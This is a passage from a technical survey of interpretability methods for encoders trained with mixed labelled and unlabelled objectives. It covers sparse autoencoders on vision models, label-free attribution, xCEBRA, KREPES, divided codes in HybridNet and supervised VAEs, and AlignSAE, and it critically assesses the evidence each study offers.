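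*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of features for DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT. Each training step converts the activations of one randomly chosen network into a sparse code, then tries to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from it. The shared features ranged from colours and textures to parts and objects, and features shared by more networks tended to be more important. DINOv2 also had some features of its own, including ones for depth and geometry.

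The method favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct all three networks reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single network. But if a feature does occur in both DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, class labels were not needed to produce it.

Other work emphasises the differences. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports qualitatively different features in CLIP and DINOv2 and attributes them to the training objectives. It also tests what features do, for instance by suppressing "sand" or "grass" in a segmentation task while leaving the rest of the scene alone. These tests are good evidence that the features have the meanings people gave them, but they do not establish which part of training produced the features. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted the distinct features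 that were most active for an image across a network's layers. The average was about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA (also trained without labels) and 9 for DINOv2. Training on captions may lead to codes with fewer concepts per image, but CLIP differs from the other two networks in more than its loss.

Even the ranking of these models depends on the measure. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a presumably supervised ViT. The monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For the autointerpretability score, a language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to predict the activations on other images, and the score is the correlation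 between the predicted and true values. The table gives both scores on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Type of sparse autoencoder | Score | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Monosemanticity | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| Standard | Autointerpretability | 0.280 | 0.211 | 0.355 |
| TopK | Monosemanticity | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| TopK | Autointerpretability | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
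| Matching pursuit | Monosemanticity | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Matching pursuit | Autointerpretability | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.321 |

The ViT had the highest monosemanticity in every row and on the two other datasets. Yet with the standard and TopK autoencoders, it had the lowest autointerpretability on all three datasets. This may be because a classifier's features follow its classes. Images of one bird species look alike, which raises monosemanticity, but the captions described only the textures, shapes and colours in each patch, which may not be enough to identify a species. The autointerpretability score is also uncertain. In a user survey, it correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but over only 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient.

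Even a better measure would not show whether the training objective caused a difference between the released networks, because they also differ in training images, amount of training, recipe and often size. Any of these could produce a feature that DINOv2 has and SigLIP lacks. Grigg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fixing the architecture and dataset, although the image alterations and training lengths still differed. None of the networks in these sparse-autoencoder comparisons had a mixed objective. DINOv2 has a λ of 1. The ViT, CLIP and SigLIP have a λ of 0, because captions, like class labels, come from outside the image.

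### SigLIP 2, a released model with a mixed objective

Captions require the code to keep different information than class labels do. SigLIP is trained to classify every image-caption pair in a batch as matching or not, so its code has to keep whatever distinguishes the right caption from thousands of others, which might be a colour or a place as well as an object. Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in a network trained only to generate captions. That network was a ResNet-18, however, so its detector count is not directly comparable with those of the self-supervised AlexNets.

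*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined SigLIP's loss with a second caption-based loss of equal weight. For the second loss, a decoder generates the caption, locates the region that a phrase describes, and describes a given region. An object detector supplied the regions, so these labels come from another model, but still from outside the image and the network being trained.

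After 80% of training, the team added two unlabelled losses. In self-distillation, the encoder receives a small part of an image and has to match the output that a running average of its own past weights gives for the whole image. In masked prediction, some image patches are hidden from the encoder, and it has to match the averaged network's features for those patches. The team gave the two losses weights of 1 and 0.25, then multiplied both by a factor between 0.25 and 1 that depended on the size of the model. If each caption loss has a weight of 1, λ is 0 for the first 80% of training. For the last 20%, it is about 0.14 for the smallest model, 0.38 for the one with 400 million parameters and 0.24 for the other two sizes.

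SigLIP 2 outperformed the original SigLIP. The base model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.7% to 79.1% at the same resolution and patch size. But the new recipe also changed the training data and added the decoder, so the gain does not measure the effect of the unlabelled losses. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues cite two earlier projects, SILC and TIPS, as evidence that such losses improve segmentation, classification and retrieval, but this evidence does not show which features the encoder learns. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of SigLIP 2's mix of objectives on its representation.

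The release includes one variant, NaFlex, whose final stage of training omits the two unlabelled losses. Comparing it with the standard models would not isolate the effect of those losses, because NaFlex also processes images at several resolutions, preserves their aspect ratios and has a longer final stage. The staged recipe allows a cleaner test. A team could finish training from the same checkpoint, at 80% of training, once with the unlabelled losses and once without them, on the same images, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Model diffing could then be used to compare the two sets of encoders, and any consistent difference would come from the added losses and the altered images that they use.

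## Methods that explain a representation without a class output

Comparing two encoders can show that their codes differ, but not which parts of the input cause the difference. Attribution methods could identify those parts, but they need a single number to divide among them. A code is not a single number, and in a mixed model the class score depends only on the part of the code that the classification head uses.

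### Reducing the code to one number

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, construct the missing number from the code itself. With f for the encoder and x for the input to explain, they compute the code f(x) once and hold it fixed. For any altered input x̃, they then define

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

The function g is the inner product of the codes for x and x̃, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Since g returns a single number, an attribution method can treat it like a class score. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient for each pixel along a straight path from a blank baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the pixel's change from the baseline. The analyst applies the method to g at x̃ = x.

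The construction suits linear methods, for which the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both qualify. With aᵢ(fⱼ, x) for the attribution of coordinate j to pixel i, the label-free score of the pixel is then

Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·aᵢ(fⱼ, x)

so each coordinate counts in proportion to its value. Rotating the code leaves the score unchanged, because rotation preserves inner products. If the method's scores for an ordinary output add up to that output minus a baseline value, the label-free scores add up to the code's squared length minus a baseline value.

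Suppose that x₁ is 1 if a handwritten digit has a closed loop, that x₂ is its stroke thickness, and that the code is (x₁, 3x₂). The head uses the first coordinate as its class score, and the decoder uses both. For a digit with a loop and a thickness of 1, measured against a baseline of (0, 0), the class score attributes 1 to the loop and 0 to the thickness. The digit's code is (1, 3), so

g(x̃) = 1·x̃₁ + 3·3x̃₂ = x̃₁ + 9x̃₂

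and the label-free scores are 1 for the loop and 9 for the thickness. They add up to 10, the squared length of the code. An explanation of the class would have left out nine-tenths of this total.

If the head is linear, an analyst who has it can split the code into a part along the head's weights and a part at right angles to them. The inner product and the attributions then split the same way. In the example, the part along the weights gives the loop an attribution of 1, and the remainder gives the thickness 9. Crabbé and van der Schaar do not do this, but it follows from linearity and would suit a mixed model because it would locate the inputs behind the part of the code that the head does not use.

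### What the inner product misses

The scores depend on the scale and offset of each coordinate. If the encoder produced (x₁, 0.1x₂) and the decoder multiplied the second coordinate by 30 to compensate, the network's outputs would be identical, but the thickness score would drop from 9 to 0.01. Adding 10 to the first coordinate raises the loop's score from 1 to 11, even though biases in the head and decoder could cancel the shift. Two encoders trained at different values of λ may therefore get different attributions for the same information, unless the analyst first centres and scales their codes in the same way.

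Contrastive losses often use codes scaled to length 1, for which a plain gradient map at x̃ = x would be blank. The inner product of two such codes is at most 1 and reaches 1 at x̃ = x, so the gradient of g there is zero for every pixel. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it also uses gradients from elsewhere on the path.

Coordinates equal to zero contribute nothing to the score. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider this reasonable because, with common activation functions, zero means that a unit is inactive. But an input can matter by keeping a unit inactive. Suppose that a third coordinate is 0 for digits on lined paper and 2 for digits on plain paper. For a digit on lined paper, the lines get a score of zero from this coordinate, although removing them would change it from 0 to 2.

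### Attributing a code to training examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar also adapt methods that explain a code by pointing to training examples. Some of these methods estimate how the loss on a test input would change if one example had been missing from training. One estimate uses saved checkpoints of the network:

Σₜ ηₜ·⟨∇L(x, θₜ), ∇L(xₙ, θₜ)⟩

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ for the learning rate, x for the test input and xₙ for the training example. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on xₙ also lowers the loss on x, and the score is positive. In the label-free version, L is the unlabelled loss and the gradients cover only the encoder's weights, because the decoder is usually not used later. The method is hard to extend to contrastive losses, which depend on several inputs at once.

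Other methods use only the codes, either listing the training examples whose codes are nearest to that of the test input or approximating its code by a weighted average of training codes. These methods work for any encoder, including a contrastive one, but they measure similarity instead of influence. An image can have a nearly identical code without having affected training, and the methods would work just as well on images that the network had never seen.

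### How the tests worked

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the methods on three encoders trained without labels: a denoising autoencoder on MNIST, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings and a SimCLR network on CIFAR-10. For feature importance, they replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how much the representation changed. It changed sharply with the first few features, then more slowly. The change was much larger than when they replaced random features. Integrated Gradients performed best on all three encoders.

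To test example importance, they scored 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 test inputs and counted how many of the top examples had the same class as the test input. The top examples matched much more often than the bottom ones, and methods that use codes usually did better than methods that use the loss. This tests the encoder as much as the explanation. If a code mostly reflects stroke thickness, a correct method will pick digits of the same thickness and score poorly. Training the encoder partly on labels would probably raise the score even if the explanations were no more accurate.

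Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared four MNIST encoders. Three were autoencoders, trained to reconstruct images, denoise them or fill in missing parts, and the fourth was trained as a classifier. Pixel-level saliency maps correlated at 0.31 to 0.39 among the autoencoders and at 0.32 to 0.44 between the classifier and the autoencoders, so training on labels changed the maps no more than switching from one unlabelled task to another. Example importance correlated at 0.10 to 0.12 among the autoencoders and at 0.06 to 0.07 between the classifier and the autoencoders. They call the second range substantially lower and suggest that the classifier groups examples by labels the autoencoders never received. However, the gap is not large given standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 over five runs.

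The correlations also lack the most useful baseline, the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starts. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the training task. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead compare the saliency maps with the eye fixations of two people, which typically correlate about as well. The encoders all use λ = 0 or 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed encoder's attributions would lie between those of the unmixed ones.

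When training encourages each coordinate to represent a separate factor, a separate saliency map for each coordinate might be more informative than a sum over coordinates. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on 120 variational autoencoders trained this way on each of two datasets, and found the separate maps hard to interpret. Stronger encouragement to separate factors made the maps slightly less similar to each other on MNIST (a rank correlation of −0.15) but more similar on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes (0.43). A shape's size and position both affect the pixels at its edges, so coordinates for different factors may depend on the same pixels.

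The masking test also works with properties larger than a pixel. An analyst could turn a photograph grey to remove colour, blur it to remove fine texture, or shuffle its patches to break up shapes, and measure how far the code moves and how much the class score changes. If removing colour moved the code far but left every class score the same, the code would contain colour information that the head does not use. These shifts are hard to compare across properties, since shuffling patches changes many more pixels than a slight blur, and a shuffled photograph is unlike anything in the training set. Comparing the effect of the same edit across several values of λ would be safer.

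### xCEBRA and the question of which inputs a factor drives

Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, combine losses that use labels with losses that don't to get better attributions. Their method, xCEBRA, works on recordings of many neurons over time. They want to know which neurons respond to a factor such as the animal's position, so the attribution should describe the process that generated the data, and the encoder is only a tool for studying that process.

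In its hybrid form, xCEBRA applies one contrastive loss to a few coordinates of the code and another to the whole code. The first uses behavioural labels, such as the animal's position. It pairs each moment with another at which the position differed by about as much as it typically changes in one time step, and draws their codes together. The two moments may be far apart in the recording. The second loss uses only time and draws the codes of adjacent moments together. In the experiments on synthetic data, the two losses have equal weight (λ = 0.5).

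Schneider and colleagues then use the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every code coordinate with respect to every neuron. They penalize the sum of its squared entries during training and invert the matrix afterwards.

A case with two factors and two neurons shows why the inversion matters. Let factor z₁ drive both neurons and z₂ only the second, so that x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. A perfect encoder recovers z₂ as x₂ − x₁. Its gradient for z₂ is −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, so ordinary attribution links both neurons to z₂. That is a correct description of the encoder, which needs the first neuron in order to subtract z₁, but z₂ has no effect on that neuron. Inverting the full Jacobian gives the right answer:

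| | Effect of z₁ | Effect of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both losses contribute to this result. An encoder trained only on labels for z₂ would have the single gradient (−1, 1), whose generalised inverse, (−½, ½), wrongly includes the first neuron. The inversion can remove the effect of z₁ only if the code contains z₁, and here the time loss puts it there. The labels separate the two factors, which training on time alone might leave mixed in a code such as (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). That code has all the information but no coordinate for either factor.

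The penalty matters when there are more neurons than factors. If two neurons both equal z, an encoder can recover z from the first neuron, from the second or from their average. The Jacobians of these encoders are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with sums of squares of 1, 1 and ½. The average therefore has the lowest penalty, and its generalised inverse, (1, 1), correctly links both neurons to z. The generalised inverse of (1, 0) would miss the second neuron.

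### What the theorem guarantees

Schneider and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an encoder that minimises the penalised loss has an inverted Jacobian with zeros exactly where a factor does not affect a neuron. The theorem covers only whether a connection exists, not its strength. If a factor has several dimensions, as position does, the guarantee separates it from other factors but not its dimensions from each other.

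The proof assumes that no two states of the factors produce the same recording, and that each factor changes over time independently of the others. It also requires the loss's similarity measure to match the way the factors change, and the recorded behaviour to correspond one-to-one with its factor. Real recordings are noisy and finite. An animal's next position also depends on its speed and heading, so these factors do not change strictly independently.

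A second theorem helps detect useless labels. If the behaviour is unrelated to the recording, the labelled loss cannot fall below ln N, where N is the number of negative examples, and the code collapses to a single point. With 1,000 negative examples, ln N is about 6.9, so a labelled loss that stays at that value would suggest the labels are useless. In hybrid training, the analyst has to check the labelled loss separately, because the time loss can fall even when the labels are useless.

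### Results for label-only and hybrid training

The main tests used synthetic data in which the true connections were known. One factor drove all the inputs, and a second, labelled factor drove only some of them. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for recovering the connections, where random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. "Supervised" training predicts the labels directly, and "supervised contrastive" training uses the labelled contrastive loss alone.

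| Training | Jacobian penalty | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Inverted Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 81.0 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| Supervised | Yes | 84.9 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | No | 81.9 | 80.6 | 77.5 |
| Supervised contrastive | Yes | 82.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Hybrid | No | 83.9 | 79.2 | 87.9 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 86.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 |

Schneider and colleagues made sure that all the models predicted the labelled variable almost perfectly, so accuracy does not explain the differences in their scores. Inverting the Jacobian gave no benefit after label-only training but raised the score by about ten points after hybrid training with the penalty, as the two-neuron example would suggest. With ordinary gradients, the penalised hybrid model scored lower than the penalised supervised one, so the mixed objective was not enough by itself.

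Unlike label-only training, hybrid training also allows attribution to an unlabelled factor. When Schneider and colleagues labelled the other factor instead, the inverted Jacobian scored 99.2 for the unlabelled factor with the penalty and 84.2 without it. The main comparisons do not include a network trained on time alone, so they do not measure how much the labels add. The version of xCEBRA with the best results uses labels, although Schneider and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised and say it outperforms supervised baselines.

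The evidence from neural data is weaker. In one test, a simulated rat had 400 neurons that encoded position, speed or head direction. Schneider and colleagues trained four coordinates of the code on position and ten on time, and xCEBRA identified the neurons that encode position with a perfect score. Several other combinations of training and attribution also scored perfectly, so the test does not favour the hybrid model. In recordings from real rats, xCEBRA's attributions matched known cell types such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. This is a useful but incomplete check, because nobody knows the full set of true connections in a rat's brain. Hybrid training took about three times as long as the supervised baseline.

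### KREPES and influential unlabelled examples

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, explain codes through training examples at a much larger scale. Their framework, KREPES, replaces a trained network with a simpler model based on a kernel, a function k that measures the similarity of two inputs. Two inputs are similar here if a small change in the network's weights would affect their codes in similar ways. The code of an input x is then a sum over selected training examples, called landmarks:

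f(x) = Σₗ k(xₗ, x)·Aₗ

where Aₗ is a vector that belongs to landmark xₗ. KREPES starts with vectors that capture the largest variations in the kernel, then calculates one step, ΔAₗ, that would lower the self-supervised loss. The influence of a landmark on x is

k(xₗ, x)·‖ΔAₗ‖

A landmark with a similarity of 0.8 and a step of length 0.5 has an influence of 0.40. One with a similarity of 0.9 and a step of length 0.1 has an influence of 0.09, so the most similar landmark is not always the most influential. Negative similarities give negative influences, which Zarvandi and colleagues interpret as pushing codes apart. They say that starting from the kernel isolates the effect of the self-supervised loss, but the kernel comes from a network already trained on that loss, so the starting point reflects it too.

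The simpler model approximates the network fairly closely. Its accuracy was within about 1.1 percentage points of the network's on five datasets, and its ranking of class probabilities correlated with the network's at 0.78 to 0.88. On Adult-1M, a set of a million census records, the top landmark had the same class as the test record 87.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the nearest neighbour in the code. On forest cover records, the figures were 77.2% and 55.0%.

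Another check by Zarvandi and colleagues uses a weak baseline. They removed the ten most influential landmarks for a test input and measured how much the confidence of a classifier that takes a vote among the 50 nearest codes fell. On Adult-1M, confidence fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.0003 or less after removing ten random examples. Ten random examples out of a million will hardly ever be among the 50 nearest, so almost any method that finds close neighbours would beat this baseline.

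Zarvandi and colleagues also counted how many of the strongest landmarks it takes to include all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The count ranged from 12 for Barlow Twins, a loss that makes the code's coordinates uncorrelated, to 81 for spectral contrastive learning. Losses with lower counts gave more accurate classifiers. They conclude that the networks prioritise landmarks from distinct classes. But random selection would need about 29 landmarks on average, so the counts for SimCLR (27) and the non-contrastive method BYOL (26) are no better than chance.

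For each feature of a record in Adult-1M, Zarvandi and colleagues measured how closely the influential landmarks agreed with the test record, then subtracted the same measure for random examples. Gender and relationship status scored much higher than education or occupation. This suggests that the code groups people by gender, an example of the shortcuts that unsupervised models can learn. Zarvandi and colleagues conclude that the model uses demographic proxies for income, but income played no part in the training, so such a proxy could arise only if someone later trained a classifier on the code.

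The ranking may also depend on how the data record each feature. Agreement on a feature is 1 minus the difference between two records' values, divided by the feature's range. If two-thirds of the people are men, two random records have an average agreement of 0.56 on gender, which can rise by 0.44. If education runs from 1 to 16 and two random people differ by 3 on average, their average agreement is 0.8 and can rise by only 0.2. Features with two values therefore have an advantage, and comparing each score with its maximum would be fairer.

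### Using the methods on mixed models

Only xCEBRA has results for a mixed objective. The table compares what the four methods need and what they can find.

| Method | Requires | Identifies | Main validation | Mixed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-product attribution | An encoder and a baseline input | Input features that contribute to the code | Masking features and measuring the shift in the code | No |
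| Label-free example importance | Training examples and, for some versions, gradients of the loss | Examples that lowered the loss or have similar codes | Class agreement | No |
| xCEBRA | Time series, behavioural labels and its own training procedure | Inputs that a factor affects | Known connections in synthetic data | Yes |
| KREPES | A trained encoder, its loss and a set of landmarks | Influential unlabelled examples | Class agreement and removal of landmarks | No |

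The inner-product method does not depend on how the encoder was trained, so it should work on a mixed-objective model without changes. It would not show which loss produced a feature. Model diffing can help with that, but only if the model was trained in stages.

The checkpoint method for example importance could be adapted to separate the two losses, though none of these papers tests this. In a mixed model, the gradient for a training example is the weighted sum of its two losses' gradients. Its inner product with the gradient of the labelled loss on a test input therefore splits into two terms, one for the example's label and one for its reconstruction. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the unweighted inner products at one checkpoint are 4 for the label and −1 for the reconstruction. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the label contributes 2 and the reconstruction −0.5, so learning to reconstruct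 this image slightly hindered classification of the test input.

The split covers only the direct effect of each step. Earlier reconstruction steps may have made the label more useful by changing the encoder, and the calculation would attribute that gain to the label. To test the estimate, a researcher could retrain the network several times with the image's label but without its reconstruction loss, and check whether the loss on the test input falls as predicted.

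## Models that reserve part of the code for labels

In an ordinary mixed model, both losses shape the whole code, so an analyst has to find out after training which coordinates encode which properties. Some designers try to decide this before training by reserving certain coordinates for labelled properties and leaving the rest for the other information the decoder uses. If this division holds, an analyst can read a labelled property directly from its coordinates.

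### A divided code and its loophole

Write the code as z = (zₙ, z_f), where zₙ is the named part and z_f the free part. The head h receives only the named part, and the decoder g receives both:

L = (1 − λ)·L_lab(h(zₙ), y) + λ·‖x − g(zₙ, z_f)‖²

The gradient from the classification loss reaches only zₙ, while the gradient from the reconstruction loss reaches both zₙ and z_f. This eases the trade-off between classification and reconstruction, because the model can store details such as stroke thickness in z_f, which the classification head does not use.

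However, the formula does not prevent label information from also entering the free part of the code, which researchers call leakage. In the earlier example, the input has a label coordinate y of variance 1 and an independent nuisance n of variance 4. The intended code, zₙ = y and z_f = n, makes both losses zero. So does the code zₙ = y and z_f = n + 2y, because the decoder can recover the nuisance as z_f − 2zₙ. In this second code, a linear probe on z_f explains half of the label's variance.

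A longer free part makes the problem worse, since it could hold both y and n, and the decoder could then ignore zₙ. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) reports a related problem in models trained on pairs of images labeled only with the attribute that changed. Reconstruction may not separate the attributes if the code has too many dimensions.

Information can also leak into the named part. Suppose the named coordinates are scores for two classes. The codes (5, 0) and (9, 0) both give the first class a probability above 99%, so the labelled loss is nearly the same for both when that class is correct, and the model can use the difference between them to store stroke thickness.

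### HybridNet's two branches

*HybridNet* (Robert, Thome and Cord, 2018) divides the network as well as the code. One encoder feeds a classifier and a decoder, and a second encoder feeds only its own decoder. Each decoder produces an image, and the sum of the two images has to match the input.

Robert and colleagues foresaw that the free branch might do all the reconstruction, in which case the unlabelled loss would teach the classifier's encoder nothing. With only the final reconstruction loss, this is what happened. They made two additions to prevent it:

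- Each decoder also has to rebuild the intermediate layers of its own encoder.
- For each image, the final reconstruction loss trains only the branch whose partial image is further from the input. If the classified branch has an error of 0.8 and the free branch 0.3, only the classified branch receives the gradient.

They also added a stability loss, a form of consistency loss, because with few labels the classification loss alone might be too weak to make the classified branch learn invariant features.

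The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Model | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 63.4 | 71.5 | 79.0 |
| Classifier, stability loss | 65.6 | 74.6 | 81.3 |
| Single autoencoder, stability loss | 71.8 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
| Two branches, classification and reconstruction only | 63.2 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Two branches, all losses | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.6 |

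The complete model was the most accurate, but it beat a single autoencoder with the stability loss by only 1.2 to 2.3 points. The single autoencoder therefore achieved most of the gain over the plain classifier without a divided code.

The partial images suggest that the two branches capture partly different features. For a blue car, the classified branch produced a blurry car in roughly the right colours, and the free branch added its exact colour and the details of its shape. On larger photographs, the free branch also added texture, lettering and background.

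These pictures show what each decoder reconstructs, which is weaker evidence about what each code contains. The classified branch evidently kept some information beyond the class, since it reconstructs the car's colour, which does not identify it as a car. The balancing rule encourages this by training that branch to reconstruct more of the image whenever it contributes less than the free branch. The details of shape in the free branch might also be enough to identify the car, but the ablations do not test this by probing the free code for the class.

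### Explanations that a decoder can draw

In Kingma and colleagues' model M2, the named part is the class and the free part is the continuous code. For an image x with label y, training maximises

U(x, y) = E[log p(x | y, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from the class and the code. The second penalises the difference between the distribution of the codes and a standard distribution. If the model assigns an unlabelled image a 90% probability of being a 7 and a 10% probability of being a 1, the objective is 0.9·U(x, 7) + 0.1·U(x, 1), plus a term that rewards uncertainty about the class.

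*Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) changes this design to explain a classifier by showing which changes to an image should not affect the predicted class. The classifier uses one part of the code, z₁, while the decoder uses both z₁ and the free part, z₂. To explain a prediction, the method encodes the image, holds z₁ fixed, changes z₂ and decodes the result to produce new images.

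Training maximises

α·E[log p(y | z₁)] + β·E[log p(x | z₁, z₂)] − β·KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z)) − (1 − β)·KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ q(z | x))

The last term makes the code computed from the image alone match the one computed from the image and its label, because new images come without labels. The most closely examined model, trained on MNIST, used an α of 6,000 and a β of 0.9. If we count only the classification and reconstruction terms, λ is about 0.00015, but the reconstruction term covers every pixel.

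With all labels available, their best model reached 98.2% on MNIST and 73.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.4% and 63.1% for M2. M2 was at a disadvantage because Kingma and colleagues had designed it for missing labels.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez then replaced z₂ with random values, decoded the images and classified them again. Their model kept its original prediction more often than M2 did. For a handwritten 3, they combined the generated images with an attribution method and found that the point where the upper and lower strokes meet mattered, while the strokes themselves seemed unimportant.

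A decoder that ignored z₂ would pass this test perfectly, because the images would never change. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore also measured how much the images changed, and the most accurate model produced the more varied images. Another limitation is that the same model generates and classifies the images. If it generated an ambiguous digit and still classified it as a 3, the test would count the class as unchanged. This is acceptable for explaining the classifier, but it does not establish that a person would see a 3.

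In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder together with a set of prototypes, which are learned points in the space of codes. The network measures the distance from an image's code to each prototype, and a final layer turns the distances into class scores. The decoder can turn each prototype into an image because prototypes have the same form as codes. The explanation for a digit is a set of these images, each with its distance from the digit's code, such as a nearby 7 and a distant 1.

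The code in this design has no free part. The reconstruction loss trains the decoder, which turns the prototypes from unreadable lists of numbers into pictures. Another loss term pulls each prototype towards the code of some training image, because the decoder may produce a meaningless picture from a point unlike any code it was trained on. Even a clear picture of a prototype does not show why an image is close to it, since the distance depends on every coordinate of the code, including ones that make little visible difference.

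### How many labels are enough

A designer who wants a separate coordinate for every property needs labels for those properties as well as for the class. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how few labels are enough. They trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. Most were variational autoencoders with an added penalty meant to give each factor its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues had earlier proved that no method can guarantee this separation without labels or built-in assumptions.

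The researchers either trained many models without labels and used 100 or 1,000 labelled images to choose the best, or used the labelled images to add a loss that ties the first coordinates of the code to the true values of the factors, one coordinate per factor. With the second method, they held back a tenth of the labelled images, so "100 labels" means 90 for training and 10 for choosing a model. A hundred images made up 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, depending on the dataset.

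With just 100 labels, choosing among models trained without labels worked well, but training on the labels usually worked better. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model trained on 100 labels came first. Each trial used a random dataset and a random measure of separation.

| Type of label | Trials won by training on the labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5 |
| Rounded to at most five values | 64.8 |
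| 10% of values random | 67.5 |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0 |

An encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images, so the mixture helped. But the percentages count wins and do not measure the size of the improvements.

The last row is the closest to how a divided code would be used in practice, where people have names for only some properties. There, training on 100 labels was no better than using them to choose a model, although training on 1,000 labels did better in 62.6% of trials. Locatello and colleagues also point out that the usual scores measure how well all factors are separated. These scores are not designed to test whether a few named factors are separate from the unnamed rest.

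Spurr, Aksan and Hilliges (2017) studied a mixture of named and free codes in *Guiding InfoGAN with Semi-Supervision*. Their network generates images from both kinds of code, and a second network is trained to recover the codes from the images. On MNIST, at least 132 labels (0.22% of the images) were needed for a noticeable effect, and the other datasets needed up to 10%. With those labels, the named codes captured the digits in photographs of house numbers, which the version without labels had failed to do. However, a noticeable effect on the named codes is a modest standard and is little evidence of what remained in the free ones.

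### Sparse autoencoders trained with labels

Recent work applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which are interpretability tools trained on the activations of a frozen network. Adding labels to this training gives the autoencoder a mixed objective, even if the network was trained without one, and does not change the network. A named feature shows that the autoencoder can compute the concept from the activations, but not that the network represents the concept as a separate feature. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in *AlignSAE*.

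Yang and colleagues studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Their sparse autoencoder has 10,000 free features and six named ones, called slots, for the six facts that a question can ask about, such as a person's university or employer. It first learns to reconstruct the activations without labels. A second stage adds three losses:

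- The alignment loss makes the slot for the right fact the most active.
- The decorrelation loss penalises statistical association between slots and free features.
- The value loss requires the right slot to predict the first token of the answer.

Each slot is a single number, so the value loss rewards a "university" slot whose strength carries information about which university it is, and the slot is therefore meant to encode more than the label.

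At layer 6, in the middle of the network, the correct slot was the most active for every test question and for 91.2% of questions in new wording. Yang and colleagues then tested whether the slots could control the model. They asked GPT-2 for one fact, added the direction of another fact's slot to the activations, and counted how often the model correctly gave the second fact instead. In one case, boosting the "university" slot during a question about a birth date made it answer with the person's university. The success rate is 84.7% in their detailed results but 94.8% in the abstract.

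It is unclear how much reserving slots for labels increases reconstruction error. The error was about 1,100 times larger at layer 6 than at layer 0, where the slots hardly worked, but activations at different layers can differ greatly in scale. A comparison with an unsupervised sparse autoencoder on the same layer would isolate the effect of the reserved slots.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) removed the free part of the code. They described about 1,500 image prompts by the concepts in them, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", and gave each concept a block of ten coordinates. A block is zero when its concept is absent and has the same learned values in every prompt where the concept is present. A decoder reconstructs the prompt's embedding, the vector that Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses to generate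 an image. The only loss is reconstruction, so λ is 1, and the labels affect training by determining which coordinates can be nonzero.

The team inspected more than 50 images, and swapping the blocks for dark and blond hair changed the hair colour in all of them, including those with combinations absent from training. Some edits also altered other parts of the picture. This is likely when the code has no free part, because any regularity missing from the concept list must go into a named block or be lost. If prompts about horses usually mentioned a plain, the "on horseback" block would reconstruct them better if it also encoded the plain.

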